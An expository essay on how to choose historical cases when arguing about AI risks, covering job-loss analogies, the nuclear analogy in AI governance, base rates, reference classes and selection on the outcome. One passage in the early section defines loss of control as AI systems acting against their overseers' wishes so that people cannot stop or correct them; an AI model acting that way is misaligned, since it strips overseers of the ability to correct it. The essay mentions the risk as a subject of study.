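# Choosing Historical Cases in Arguments About the Risks of the AI Transition

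## What a historical case is asked to prove about AI

People who disagree about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from history. They describe how an earlier case turned out, such as a technology, a weapons programme, a conquest or an oil economy, and infer that AI will turn out much the same way. The strength of such an argument depends heavily on how its author chose the case. Political scientists have worked on how to choose cases since about 1970, mainly to compare countries, and their rules also apply to arguments about AI.

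The dispute about jobs is a good example. In The New York Sun's *Fears Over AI Stealing Jobs*, the columnist Stephen Moore likens present worries to the old expectation that automated teller machines (ATMs) would eliminate bank tellers. The machines took over counting money, and the work they could not do became more valuable. Grant Slatton chose horses instead, in a reply on the social network X to the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok, who had argued that human labour would keep its value even beside AI as capable as people. Tabarrok (2025) restates the objection in *What About The Horses?*. Engines put horses out of work and shrank their numbers, although there must still have been some task at which a horse was relatively useful. On this reasoning, people might fare no better.

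Moore and Slatton were not answering each other, and they could agree on all the facts. Tellers outlasted the arrival of the ATM, and horses lost their work. They differ over which episode a worker facing AI resembles and, less obviously, over where an episode ends. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, railways pushed horses out of some transport entirely, but new work for horses kept appearing elsewhere until the internal combustion engine arrived as a general substitute, and horse employment collapsed in the first half of the twentieth century. As late as 1915, a tractor sales booklet promised that farms would always keep some horses for "the light jobs". If the case ended in 1900, horses would look like Moore's tellers, who still had work after the new technology arrived.

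American teller employment held up as ATMs spread but has fallen since customers began banking on their phones, so the same occupation can support either conclusion about whether technology eliminates jobs. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, separates the ATM phase from the mobile banking phase and places AI nearer to the ATM phase for now. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) offers two cases besides tellers and horses. One is telephone switchboard operators, who numbered 350,000 in the United States in 1950 and whose job then disappeared. The other is village blacksmiths, who by the 1900 census were too few to count as a separate occupation.

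Job loss is one of several risks people associate with the AI transition, the period in which AI comes to do most of the work, research and decision-making that people do now. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop or correct them. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists this risk in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) alongside economic disruption and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and thinks commercial racing makes them all more acute. A third risk is concentration of power. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of the leading AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because in both cases one person makes decisions that could harm millions. War is a fourth risk. *The Artificial General Intelligence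 Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) collects papers on how a race between the United States and China might unsettle relations between states, though one of them, by Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development could steady those relations. Finally, AI systems that many people have come to depend on could cause accidents, meaning harms that nobody intended.

### Cases, populations and base rates

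The spread of nuclear weapons can illustrate the basic terms. In the 1960s President John F. Kennedy feared that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have such weapons by the 1970s. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) counts ten states that have ever acquired them, although dozens could have done so. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal.

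Suppose someone claims that a state able to build nuclear weapons will build them if a rival already has them. The *cause* (X) is a nuclear-armed rival, and the *outcome* (Y) is that the state builds its own weapons. A *case* is one bounded episode, such as Pakistan's path from India's first nuclear test in 1974 to its own tests in 1998. The *population* is every case the claim is meant to cover, here all the states with the necessary technology and money, including those that are never discussed because they built no weapons. The *mechanism* is the chain of steps from X to Y: the rival's test alarms the government, the government concludes that its army cannot deter a nuclear attack, it funds a weapons programme, and the programme succeeds.

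The *base rate* is the share of the population in which the outcome occurred:

base rate = cases with the outcome ÷ all cases in the population

If Vermeer's "dozens" means 40 states, the base rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent. If somebody counts all 193 members of the United Nations, most of which could not build a bomb if they tried, it drops to about 5 per cent. A reader who has studied only the ten nuclear states will find that every one of them built the bomb, which is true and tells that reader nothing about how likely the next state is to do so. (Choosing cases because of how they ended goes by the name of selection on the outcome.)

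The base rate does not establish cause. Pakistan fits the claim about rivals, but Japan is within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles and has the technology to build nuclear weapons, yet has not built any. The reason may be the American alliance, the memory of Hiroshima, Japan's dependence on trade, or its constitution. We cannot observe what Japan would have done without the alliance.

### Why political scientists had to think about choosing cases

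Researchers in comparative politics, who study why politics differs between countries, face this obstacle all the time. They have fewer than two hundred countries to study, and far fewer revolutions or transitions to democracy. They also cannot assign a constitution or an oil field to a country at random.

*Case Studies* (Levy 2008) traces how several answers developed to the problem of drawing conclusions from a small number of cases. In 1971 Arend Lijphart described the problem as having too few cases for the number of variables that might matter. He first advised researchers to raise the ratio of cases to variables, but by 1975 he preferred choosing a few closely comparable cases, so that careful selection would partly substitute for laboratory controls. Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune had set out two ways of matching countries in 1970. A researcher can compare countries that are alike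 in most respects but ended differently and look for what separates them, or compare countries that are unlike in most respects but ended the same way and look for what they share. Harry Eckstein added in 1975 that cases differ in how much they can teach, because a theory gains more support by holding where it seemed least likely to hold than by holding where everybody expected it to.

Drawing cases at random, as pollsters do, is unreliable when a study can cover only a few. Seawright and Gerring (2008) showed this in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* with a small computer experiment, which sampled from a population in which some quantity runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. Over 500 samples of 1,000 cases each, the sample averages had a standard deviation of about 0.009, so almost all of them were very close to the true average. Over 500 samples of five cases each, the standard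 deviation was about 0.128, so roughly one such sample in three will miss the true average by more than an eighth of the whole range. Random samples are right on average, but a single small sample can be far off, so someone who can study only five countries has to choose them deliberately.

Researchers who choose a case deliberately need to give reasons, and some familiar reasons are weak. Levy reports that "historical importance" no longer justifies a choice, unless the researcher only wants to explain that one episode. Seawright and Gerring accept that time, money, access and a case's fame will influence what people study, but none of these explains why one case is better evidence than another. Researchers who start from a convenient or famous case should at least work out afterwards how it compares with the rest of the population. They should also be able to say what it is a case *of*,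 which Levy treats as a central question. Parts of the Cuban missile crisis, for example, are cases of coercive diplomacy, of crisis management and of how leaders form beliefs, but the crisis as a whole is not a case of anything in particular. Each of those parts should be compared with a different set of cases.

### How researchers on AI governance choose now

Gibbons notes that analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, and that the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to have "won out". The most systematic account of how scholars use the nuclear comparison is Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews 43 works. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints, reports and policy briefs, combining "artificial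 intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and then checked reference lists for further works. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, but excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI.

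The 43 works fall into four problem areas. Some study the early years of the technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 through the first attempts at control. Toby Ord shows how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, and concludes that AI developers cannot put off safety work until the last moment and rely on secrecy to keep rivals behind. Others deal with international security. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance through their ability to attack each other's AI infrastructure. A large group considers international institutions, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.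 Most of these works stress that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. The most recent group looks at domestic regulation: rules that require developers to show that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, liability law, and incident reporting.

Levy's question is useful here because these works use different cases. Ord's episode is a case of secrecy among rival laboratories. The IAEA is a case of international inspection and belongs with the inspection systems for other weapons. Nuclear power regulation belongs with the regulation of aviation and pharmaceuticals. The 43 works on "the nuclear analogy" are therefore not 43 pieces of evidence for one conclusion. Answering Levy's question can also rule out the nuclear case altogether. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) describes the present AI race as a matter of political economy, of private fortunes and risky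 finance, and the Manhattan Project is a poor example of that.

Hatz mainly defends comparing AI with nuclear technology. Critics object that AI is software, that private companies lead it, and that it has uses across the economy. Hatz replies that many authors use nuclear history in ways that do not require a close likeness. They borrow concepts, such as deterrence and stability, and can use them to state exactly where AI differs. They draw cautionary lessons, for instance from the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. They also widen the range of policies that people will discuss, because a proposal to give up national control of AI is harder to dismiss if statesmen once seriously considered doing the same with the bomb.

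This defence works better for some of these uses than for others. A concept doesn't need a representative case, because its usefulness doesn't depend on its origin. Widening the policy imagination takes only one real example, because the example only has to show that something can happen, not how often it does. A cautionary lesson needs more support, because it claims that a cause tends to produce an outcome. One rejected plan is weak evidence that rivals will reject any plan that locks in one country's lead. Hatz relays Ord's caution that history supplies no direct counterfactuals, and Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's caution that they have a sample of one.

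The works mostly justify the choice of nuclear technology by its resemblance to AI. Both technologies are transformative, have civilian and military uses, grew out of scientific breakthroughs, and could do harm on a global scale. These similarities suggest that a finding might carry over to AI, but they do not show that the nuclear experience is representative of how governments handle dangerous technologies, which a reader needs to know before generalising from it. Some works in the review also include aviation, cyber technology or biotechnology.

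Vermeer's RAND report, published a year before the review, compares four technologies directly. The table lists the report's ratings and a summary of the results of governance, drawn from its histories. A "dual use" technology has both civilian and military applications.

| Technology | Security or safety risks | Dual use | High barriers to developing it | Controllable physical assets | How governance went |
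|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Far fewer nuclear states than feared; risk of war remains |
| Internet | No | Yes | Decreasing over time | Yes | Mostly successful, led by the private sector |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No | Worked at first, then failed |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No (as of 1975) | No | Yes | 1970s moratorium held; rules on human embryos broken in 2018 |

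For Vermeer, the most useful of the four cases depends on how AI turns out. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track, nuclear governance is the model to study. If it poses little risk, the Internet is. If it is dangerous and cheap to build, Vermeer leans towards genetic engineering, where scientists largely restrained themselves, and treats encryption as a warning.

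The comparison also yields a causal lesson, that rules tend to fail when they depend on controlling software or other intangible things. Encryption is the only technology in the table without controllable physical assets, and its governance ended worst. But in Vermeer's own history, American control of encryption research worked for a while after 1979, when the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, met with academics and agreed on limits. Cryptography was just as intangible then as in the 1990s, when the controls failed. Genetic engineering has cell cultures and clinics that regulators can inspect, yet a scientist in China still edited human embryos in defiance of the rules. By then the field was larger and had less agreement than when it observed the moratorium of the 1970s. In both histories, consensus among researchers weakened while the physical assets stayed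 the same, so consensus looks like the more important cause, and Vermeer also gives it great weight. But the commercial stakes had grown in both fields too. Four technologies are too few to separate that many possible causes, a difficulty that Lijphart described in 1971.

Vermeer, unlike many authors in this field, explains why the report covers these four technologies. Influential people had already proposed copying their governance for AI, and the four differ enough to yield a variety of lessons. Checking proposals already in circulation is a sensible aim for a policy report, but it favors famous cases, which may not be representative. Tooze suspects that people tend to invoke episodes with a consoling end. Seeking variety is a better reason, and close to one of the methods that Seawright and Gerring recommend, but it requires a population to choose from, and Vermeer does not list the technologies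 that the report could have included but left out. That list would be long. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* starts with the International Telegraph Union of 1865 and finds calls for new international rules after every major technology since, from civil aviation and outer space to stem cells. Vermeer mentions another candidate in a footnote, automated vehicles, which could also be described as dangerous, expensive and trackable, like the AI for which the report recommends the nuclear model.

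## Stating the claim and listing the cases it covers

"People keep saying AI is inevitable. History disagrees," Thierry (2026) wrote in a Bluesky thread. The thread lists nine technologies that societies stopped, slowed or kept rare, including blinding lasers, leaded petrol and, in Europe, genetically modified crops. It lists none that people tried and failed to stop. This omission doesn't matter if the aim is to refute the claim that no society ever turns down a profitable technology, because one sound example is enough. But without the failed attempts, readers can learn very little from the nine examples about how likely governments are to restrain AI.

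The first step in a historical argument is to write down the claim and decide what kind it is. Five kinds are common in arguments about AI, and each needs different evidence.

### Five kinds of claim

A *possibility claim* is a claim that something can happen, and one clear instance is enough to prove it. One such claim is that societies can turn down a valuable technology. Thierry points out that there is still no credible cloned human thirty years after Dolly the sheep, but this is weak evidence because few people stood to make money from cloning humans. The American ban on supersonic flight over land is better evidence, because it has lasted since 1973 and aircraft makers had an obvious interest in ending it. Refuting a possibility claim is much harder, because it requires something that rules success out, such as a law of physics. A hundred failed attempts would only make success look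 unlikely.

A *mechanism claim* needs an inside record of at least one case, good enough to show that each step between cause and outcome happened and led to the next. If a step did not happen, the mechanism was not at work in that case. One common mechanism claim is that rivals cannot hold back from building advanced AI, because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* questions this with an invented example. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country is first to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), 60 per cent if a rival country is first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Rushing makes sense if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, it raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, which may be too much risk to accept for the sake of winning. One well-documented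 arms race could show that leaders sometimes hold back because they expect the other side to.

A *frequency claim* is about how often something happens, for example that people usually end up building whatever they can build. Supporting one requires a base rate, which comes from counting either all the relevant cases or a sample chosen without regard to outcome. A single instance of restraint shows only that the rate of restraint is not zero, and even many instances can leave the rate unknown. Maas, who studies AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, declined to develop or abandoned. The rate would be 80 per cent if there had been 200 occasions for restraint, but 1 per cent if there had been 16,000.

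A *causal claim* is about the difference that a cause makes:

effect of X = share of cases with X that had the outcome − share of similar cases without X that had it

If the two shares are about equal, the claim is wrong. But similar cases are hard to find. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke examined six attempts by scientists or companies to control a risky technology themselves. Loke suggests that such attempts are more likely when the risk is prominent, the field is small, the government looks ready to step in, and journals, large customers or eminent scientists lend support. However, the most successful attempts had nearly all of these advantages at once, and Loke says they are hard to separate. Vermeer's four technologies present the same difficulty.

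A *policy lesson* is a claim that some measure would help now. It needs a causal claim about the past, a reason to expect the same effect with AI, and an estimate of what the measure would cost. A precedent alone provides none of these. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and notes that bank supervisors sometimes work this way. The precedent supports a possibility claim, that companies can operate with supervisors inside them. It does not show that the supervisors prevent disasters. American examiners were working inside Citigroup before the government had to rescue it in 2008. A policy lesson from banking would require comparing banks that had resident supervisors with similar banks that did not.

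### What belongs on the list

The second step is to list every case the claim covers, before looking at how any of them ended. It begins with Levy's question of what each episode is a case of. The Asilomar conference, which writers on AI often cite, can be described as a case of several things. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg and others obtained results that made the dangers look real, and in 1974 leading scientists called a halt to some of the experiments. At Asilomar in California in 1975 they agreed on safety rules, over the objections of James Watson and other well-known biologists, and resumed their research. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, then made the rules a condition of its grants.

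Asilomar belongs with other moratoria because scientists paused their own research. It also belongs with Hollywood's censorship of its own films because a profession headed off regulation by outsiders, which Loke considers a large part of the motive. It is not a case of giving up a technology, since the pause was short and the research resumed. The familiar story of a famous episode is also worth checking before the episode goes on any list. Katja Grace did this for Asilomar in a 67-page study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), using documents and four interviews, including one with Berg, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015).

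The boundaries of the list are its *scope conditions*, the circumstances that must hold for a finding to apply. They should be clear enough for a stranger to apply them and arrive at the same list, and they should not mention the outcome. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* meets only the first requirement. It collects situations in which somebody could expect to gain substantially from a technology but held off because of harm that would fall on others. The expected gain and the harm to others are scope conditions, but holding off is the outcome. Without that part, the definition would also cover people who went ahead. The researchers need both groups to learn when concern for others can overcome a large incentive.

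Loke's procedure is closer to what the second step requires. Loke collected 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and gave each a score of 1, 3 or 5 on three questions: whether private actors led the effort, whether the risk fell on third parties, and whether the effort concerned a technology. A weighted average then ranked the leads by their similarity to AI development:

score = (2 × private + 1 × third parties + 2 × technology) ÷ 5

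An effort that scored 5, 3 and 5 would get 4.6 overall. Seven efforts seemed similar enough, but Loke dropped one, on early American aviation law, for lack of information. None of the three questions is about success, and two of the remaining six efforts had failed. Loke calls the ratings "highly subjective", but because they are explicit, a reader who disagrees can change a score and see which cases drop out. The list still doesn't cover all risky technologies, because it includes only industries in which somebody made a specific effort. Loke thinks it probably misses those where self-governance developed gradually.

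### Which negative cases to admit

A list needs negative cases, in which the outcome did not happen, but there is almost no limit to how many could be included. Theda Skocpol's 1979 book on social revolutions compared countries that had revolutions with a few that did not. The United States in 1900 and Canada in 1890 had no revolution either, but Skocpol left them out, and few readers would object. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) turned this intuition into a rule that a negative case belongs in the comparison only if the outcome was possible there.

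Their reason goes back to a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel posed in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe seems to confirm it. In research on revolutions, peaceful, prosperous countries are like the white shoe. They fit almost any theory, and there are enough of them to hide what the informative cases show. Suppose revolution is possible in 20 countries, of which ten have a financial crisis and ten do not. Five countries in each group have a revolution, so the crisis makes no difference. If we add 80 countries like Canada in 1890, with no crisis and no chance of revolution, the rate with a crisis is still 5 in 10, but the rate without one falls to 5 in 90, or about 6 per cent. Financial crises now seem to make revolution nine times as likely.

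Mahoney and Goertz use two tests to decide what counts as possible. A case qualifies if at least one suspected cause was present, unless some known factor ruled the outcome out. For the restraint of technology, the first test excludes the zip fastener. Nobody had warned against it, so its unhindered spread is no evidence that restraint fails. The positive cases need similar care, because a technology that could never have worked is not one that people resisted. Electric cars had a large share of the American market around 1900 and then lost it. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a 2022 essay from Maas's project, attributes the decline to drivers' preference for petrol engines, which seemed more masculine. But the batteries of the time were also poor, and if that was the real reason, the case does not belong on a list of restraint. The essay also warns that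 after a government abandons a weapon as too dangerous, observers often make the opposite error and conclude that it would never have worked.

Critics have found the principle hard to apply. *Negative case selection*, from Cambridge University Press, objects that it works best for outcomes that either happen or do not, and for theories in which causes are necessary or sufficient. Many causes only raise or lower a probability, so researchers have to decide whether, say, a 2 per cent chance of revolution counts as possible. The principle can also become circular, because a researcher needs a theory of revolutions to say where one was possible, and this may be the theory under test. Expert opinion about what is possible can also be badly wrong. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine", and a list of dangerous technologies based on his advice that year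 would have left out nuclear weapons. A sensible precaution is to list doubtful cases separately and check whether including them changes the conclusion.

### How the base rate depends on the class

Even with good scope conditions, a case belongs to many classes, and the base rate depends on which class the author counts. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Nuclear weapons are a good example. The 2022 essay counts roughly 31 to 38 weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. The table combines this count with Vermeer's ten nuclear states and the previous section's assumption that 40 states could have built the bomb.

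| Class | Members | Held back | Rate of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members of the United Nations | 193 | 183 | 95% |
| States able to build nuclear weapons | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| States that started or considered a programme | 31–38 | 21–28 | 68–74% |
| States that built nuclear weapons | 10 | 1 (South Africa, afterwards) | 10% |
| The world as a whole | 1 | 0 | 0% |

All five rates describe the same history, so a reader could quote the top of the table to argue that restraint is normal or the bottom to argue that it is hopeless. The right row depends on the claim. The row on programmes is relevant to whether a government that has begun to consider a dangerous technology can still change its mind, and it is encouraging. If a single developer could lose control of an AI system with worldwide consequences, it matters whether anybody builds it at all, and the bottom row is a closer match.

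One defence is to define the class of cases before counting. Medical researchers do this when they register a trial, but they do not yet know the results. Everyone who writes about nuclear weapons already knows roughly what happened. An author can partly avoid this problem by using a list that someone else compiled for another purpose.

Reporting the rate for several classes, as the table does, shows readers how much the rate depends on the choice of class. Readers still have to choose a class themselves, and a range from 0 to 95 per cent does not help anyone who has to decide. The author also still chooses which classes to report.

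The most useful defence is to justify each boundary by a mechanism. Most members of the United Nations never had to make a decision about the bomb, which is a good reason to discard the top row. The 2022 essay suggests another boundary. Governments and companies have found restraint easier when a technology had no profitable uses before it was finished, whereas AI companies sell one model while they develop the next. Anyone who accepts this should count only technologies that made money during development. But that will leave few cases. People who disagree about AI also often disagree about the mechanism, so each side may draw a different boundary in good faith.

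### Can a valuable, risky technology be held back?

Read literally, this is a question about whether restraint is possible, and the ban on supersonic flight over land shows that it is. People who ask it about AI usually want to know how often attempts to restrain a valuable technology succeed when the reason is the harm it might do to others. Success can mean that the people the restraint was supposed to bind held back, or that the technology did not go ahead even if they did. The next table has a column for each.

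Nine of the twelve cases come from two existing lists. Three are the cases AI Impacts has investigated from its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: nuclear power, geoengineering (here, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet) and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. The other six are all six attempts at self-governance that Loke lists. The remaining three cases, leaded petrol, the hydrogen bomb and encryption, are well-known failures, included to balance AI Impacts' list, which leaves failures out.

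| Attempt at restraint | Did people hold back? | Did the technology disappear or stay rare? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US, 1925–26: health experts warn against it | No | No |
| Fission research, 1939–40: physicists withhold papers | Yes | No |
| Hydrogen bomb, US, 1949–50: scientific advisers oppose it | No | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75: moratorium, then Asilomar rules | Yes | No |
| Vaccine challenge trials, since 1974: ethics boards resist them | Mostly | Mostly |
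| Encryption, US, 1979 to 1990s: government limits research and exports | At first | No |
| Nuclear power, Germany, to 2023: protests, then a phase-out | Yes | Yes |
| Geoengineering, since 2006: scientists and campaigners oppose experiments | So far | So far |
| Risky biology papers, 2001–11: journals restrict publication | In part | No |
| Made-to-order DNA: manufacturers screen orders and customers | Yes | No |
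| Synthetic biology: researchers try to govern themselves | No | No |
| Nanotechnology: researchers and firms try to govern themselves | No | Unclear |

People held back, at least mostly or so far, in six of the twelve cases. The technology disappeared or stayed rare in only three (25 per cent), all from AI Impacts, whose researchers were looking for that result. Without those three cases, the rate is zero in nine, or one in nine if nanotechnology counts. Neither figure is a base rate, because the three added failures were also chosen for their outcome. A better estimate would need a set of cases compiled without regard to success, and nobody seems to have made one.

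Several of the codings are debatable. Loke ranks the physicists' secrecy among the two most successful efforts. Leo Szilard and a few colleagues persuaded scientists and journal editors to keep fission research from Germany, and Enrico Fermi reluctantly suppressed an important result on carbon. But Szilard also wanted the United States to work on fission, and the secrecy held without slowing that work, which produced a bomb by 1945. Leaded petrol counts as a failure here because American officials let sales resume in 1926 after a brief suspension. Thierry counts it as a success because governments phased it out from the 1970s. Both are right about their own period, but cars spread lead through the air for some fifty years in between. The sources conflict on nanotechnology. Loke describes the attempt at self-governance as unsuccessful, while AI Impacts lists nanotechnology, without having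 investigated it, as a plausible case of restraint. They may not mean the same technology, since the word covers both new materials and hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom.

Geoengineering may not fit AI Impacts' own definition of a resisted technological temptation. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that it would cost 1 to 10 billion dollars a year and bring the world benefits of 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Large countries hold back because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small, and opponents make that research hard to fund and carry out. A government that holds back because it fears for its own rainfall is acting in its own interest, so its restraint is little evidence of whether concern for other people can stop a technology.

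Restraint can work and still be a mistake. AI Impacts estimates that resistance to challenge trials led to between 100,000 and a million deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. The case still counts as a success in a claim about how often restraint works, but the deaths matter a great deal when drawing a policy lesson from it.

In 2026 people inside the AI industry began asking for restraint. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a July statement whose signatories want the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. The blogger thezvi reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that the signatories want to prepare for coordination and are not asking anyone to change pace yet. In September Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part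 2*, calling for a slower pace, with time to make each model safe, but he considers stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable. The column on whether people held back applies to proposals like these, and Asilomar is a fair precedent because the biologists stopped briefly, agreed on rules and carried on. People who want nobody to build superintelligence at all need the other column, where the record is much worse.

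The proposals also differ in who has to hold back. Carlsmith separates restraint by a single developer from joint restraint by several, and is more hopeful about regulation within one country than about agreements between countries. A single developer can act at once, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has delayed a training run. This counts as a case of a company restraining itself, though it is too early to code the result. Amodei's plan ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, but none of the six successes in the table depended on rival governments agreeing to hold back and checking on each other.

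Arms control agreements are a better set of cases for that part of the plan. They include the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which Thierry cites, and the treaty that removed American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning that such inspection systems took decades to build and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The list would also have to include agreements that failed, such as the 1899 declaration against shells filled with poison gas, which broke down in the First World War.

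## How choosing cases by their outcome misleads

Studying only the arms control agreements that lasted cannot show that a common interest makes such agreements work. Even if all of them suited both sides, the agreements that broke down may have done so too. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, raised this objection to a practice that was then standard in comparative politics. People who wanted to explain revolutions studied revolutions, and people who wanted to explain fast growth studied countries that had grown fast. Geddes writes that in this way "one can collect only half the information needed". Researchers learn what the chosen cases have in common, but not whether the remaining cases lack it.

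Suppose that ten out of 100 developing countries grow fast, and that nine of those ten suppress trade unions. We can't tell whether suppressing unions is linked to fast growth without knowing how common it is in the other 90 countries. It could be just as common there, or much rarer.

| | Fast growth | Slow growth | Share that grew fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, unions suppressed | 9 | 9 | 50% |
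| World A, unions free | 1 | 81 | 1% |
| World B, unions suppressed | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| World B, unions free | 1 | 9 | 10% |

In world A, countries that suppress unions are about forty times as likely to grow fast. In world B, suppression makes no difference, because nine in ten slow growers suppress unions as well. A researcher who visits only the ten fast growers will find the same thing in both worlds.

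The rule behind the example is a rearrangement of Bayes' theorem. Write P(Y | X) for the share of cases with the cause X that had the outcome Y, and P(X | Y) for the share of cases with the outcome that had the cause. Then:

P(Y | X) ÷ P(Y) = P(X | Y) ÷ P(X)

A causal argument needs the left side, which measures how much more common the outcome is when the cause is present than in the whole population. From the successful cases we can learn only P(X | Y), the share of those cases with the cause, which is 90 per cent in both worlds. P(X), the share of the whole population with the cause, is 18 per cent in world A and 90 per cent in world B, so the ratio is 5 in world A and 1 in world B.

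### Labour repression and growth

Geddes's main example came from research on the admired industrialisers of the 1960s and 1970s, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over labour in their years of fastest growth, and scholars explained in several ways why this would help. Some thought it attracted foreign investors, others thought export industries needed cheap and disciplined workers, and Guillermo O'Donnell thought heavier industry required people to consume less.

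To test the idea, Geddes scored each developing country from 1 to 4 for labour repression, using the US State Department's human rights reports. A country scored 1 if its unions were free and strikes were legal and fairly common, as in India. It scored 4 if the government banned or wholly controlled the unions, if strikes never happened, or if violence against workers was very severe, as in Chile in the 1970s. Geddes then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Geddes left out communist countries because the theory did not cover them. Rich oil exporters, very small countries and countries with long civil wars were also left out, because their growth had other obvious causes.

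The *r-squared* in the next table is the share of the variation in growth that a straight-line relation with repression accounts for. It runs from 0 to 1.

| Countries compared | Relation between repression and growth | r-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Seven in East Asia | Positive | .56 |
| Developing countries in general | Slightly negative | .07 |
| Developing countries at least as advanced as South Korea | No straight-line relation | .01 |

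The five admired countries all grew fast, so they are not enough to show whether repression affects growth. A careless statistician would conclude that it doesn't, because differences in repression among the five explain none of the differences in their growth. A careless student of comparative politics would notice that all five were repressive and decide that repression matters a great deal.

The error is harder to notice in the East Asian result, because specialists on the region chose those countries by location. But income per person grew by 5.2 per cent a year in East Asia, compared with 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing the region was close to choosing the outcome. Choosing well-known cases can have the same effect if they are well known because they succeeded.

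Geddes did not claim to have shown that repression is irrelevant to growth, since a comparison of only two variables can miss a relation that would appear after allowing for other causes. Among the more advanced countries, moderate repression seemed to go with faster growth than either extreme. That pattern may only reflect something unusual about Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea, and it weakened when Geddes included a few countries that were less advanced.

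### Revolution after defeat

The second test concerned Skocpol's theory of social revolutions, which she had built mainly on France, Russia and China. In this theory, a military threat from abroad pushes officials into reforms that the dominant class opposes. If that class has its own wealth and a share of power, its resistance splits the elite. If peasant villages are also united and free from daily supervision by landlords, the peasants use the split to rebel.

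Skocpol checked two of these links against countries without revolutions. In Prussia and Japan, for example, the dominant class was too dependent on the state to block reform. Geddes found no such check on the first link, the claim that foreign threats start the sequence, and thought it needed one. France before 1789 was arguably the most powerful country in the world, and many countries under much greater threat have never had a revolution.

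Geddes tested Skocpol's theory on nine Latin American countries that had both an independent landowning class and self-governing villages. Geddes counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and also suffered an invasion or gave up territory, a much harsher threat than France had faced, and allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. Only one of the eight such defeats led to a revolution, in Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had its revolution in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without any recent defeat. Geddes concluded that a wider choice of cases would have led Skocpol to a different theory.

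One in eight may not be as poor a record for the theory as it sounds. As Jasjeet Sekhon pointed out in a 2004 article on conditional probability, the figure means little until we compare it with the rate of revolution in countries that had *not* just lost a war. We can't calculate that rate from Geddes's table, because its box for countries with neither a defeat nor a revolution contains only the words "all others".

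A rough count can fill the box. The nine countries had each been independent for about 165 years when Geddes wrote, which makes some 74 periods of twenty years. Revolution occurred in one of the eight periods that followed a defeat (12.5 per cent) and in two of the other 66 (about 3 per cent). On this count, revolution was about four times as likely after a defeat, so the table that Geddes offered against Skocpol's theory slightly supports it.

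The evidence only slightly favours a link between defeat and revolution because it depends entirely on Bolivia. If the three revolutions had fallen at random among the 74 periods, at least one would have followed a defeat about 29 per cent of the time. If the Bolivian revolution had come four years later, it would have missed the twenty-year limit, and the rate of revolution after defeat would have been zero.

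The verdict also depends on how we read Skocpol's claim. If she means that a threat is enough to produce a revolution wherever the class and village conditions hold, seven defeats without a revolution are a serious problem, whatever the rate elsewhere. If she means only that a threat makes revolution more likely, her claim is consistent with there being no revolution in seven cases out of eight.

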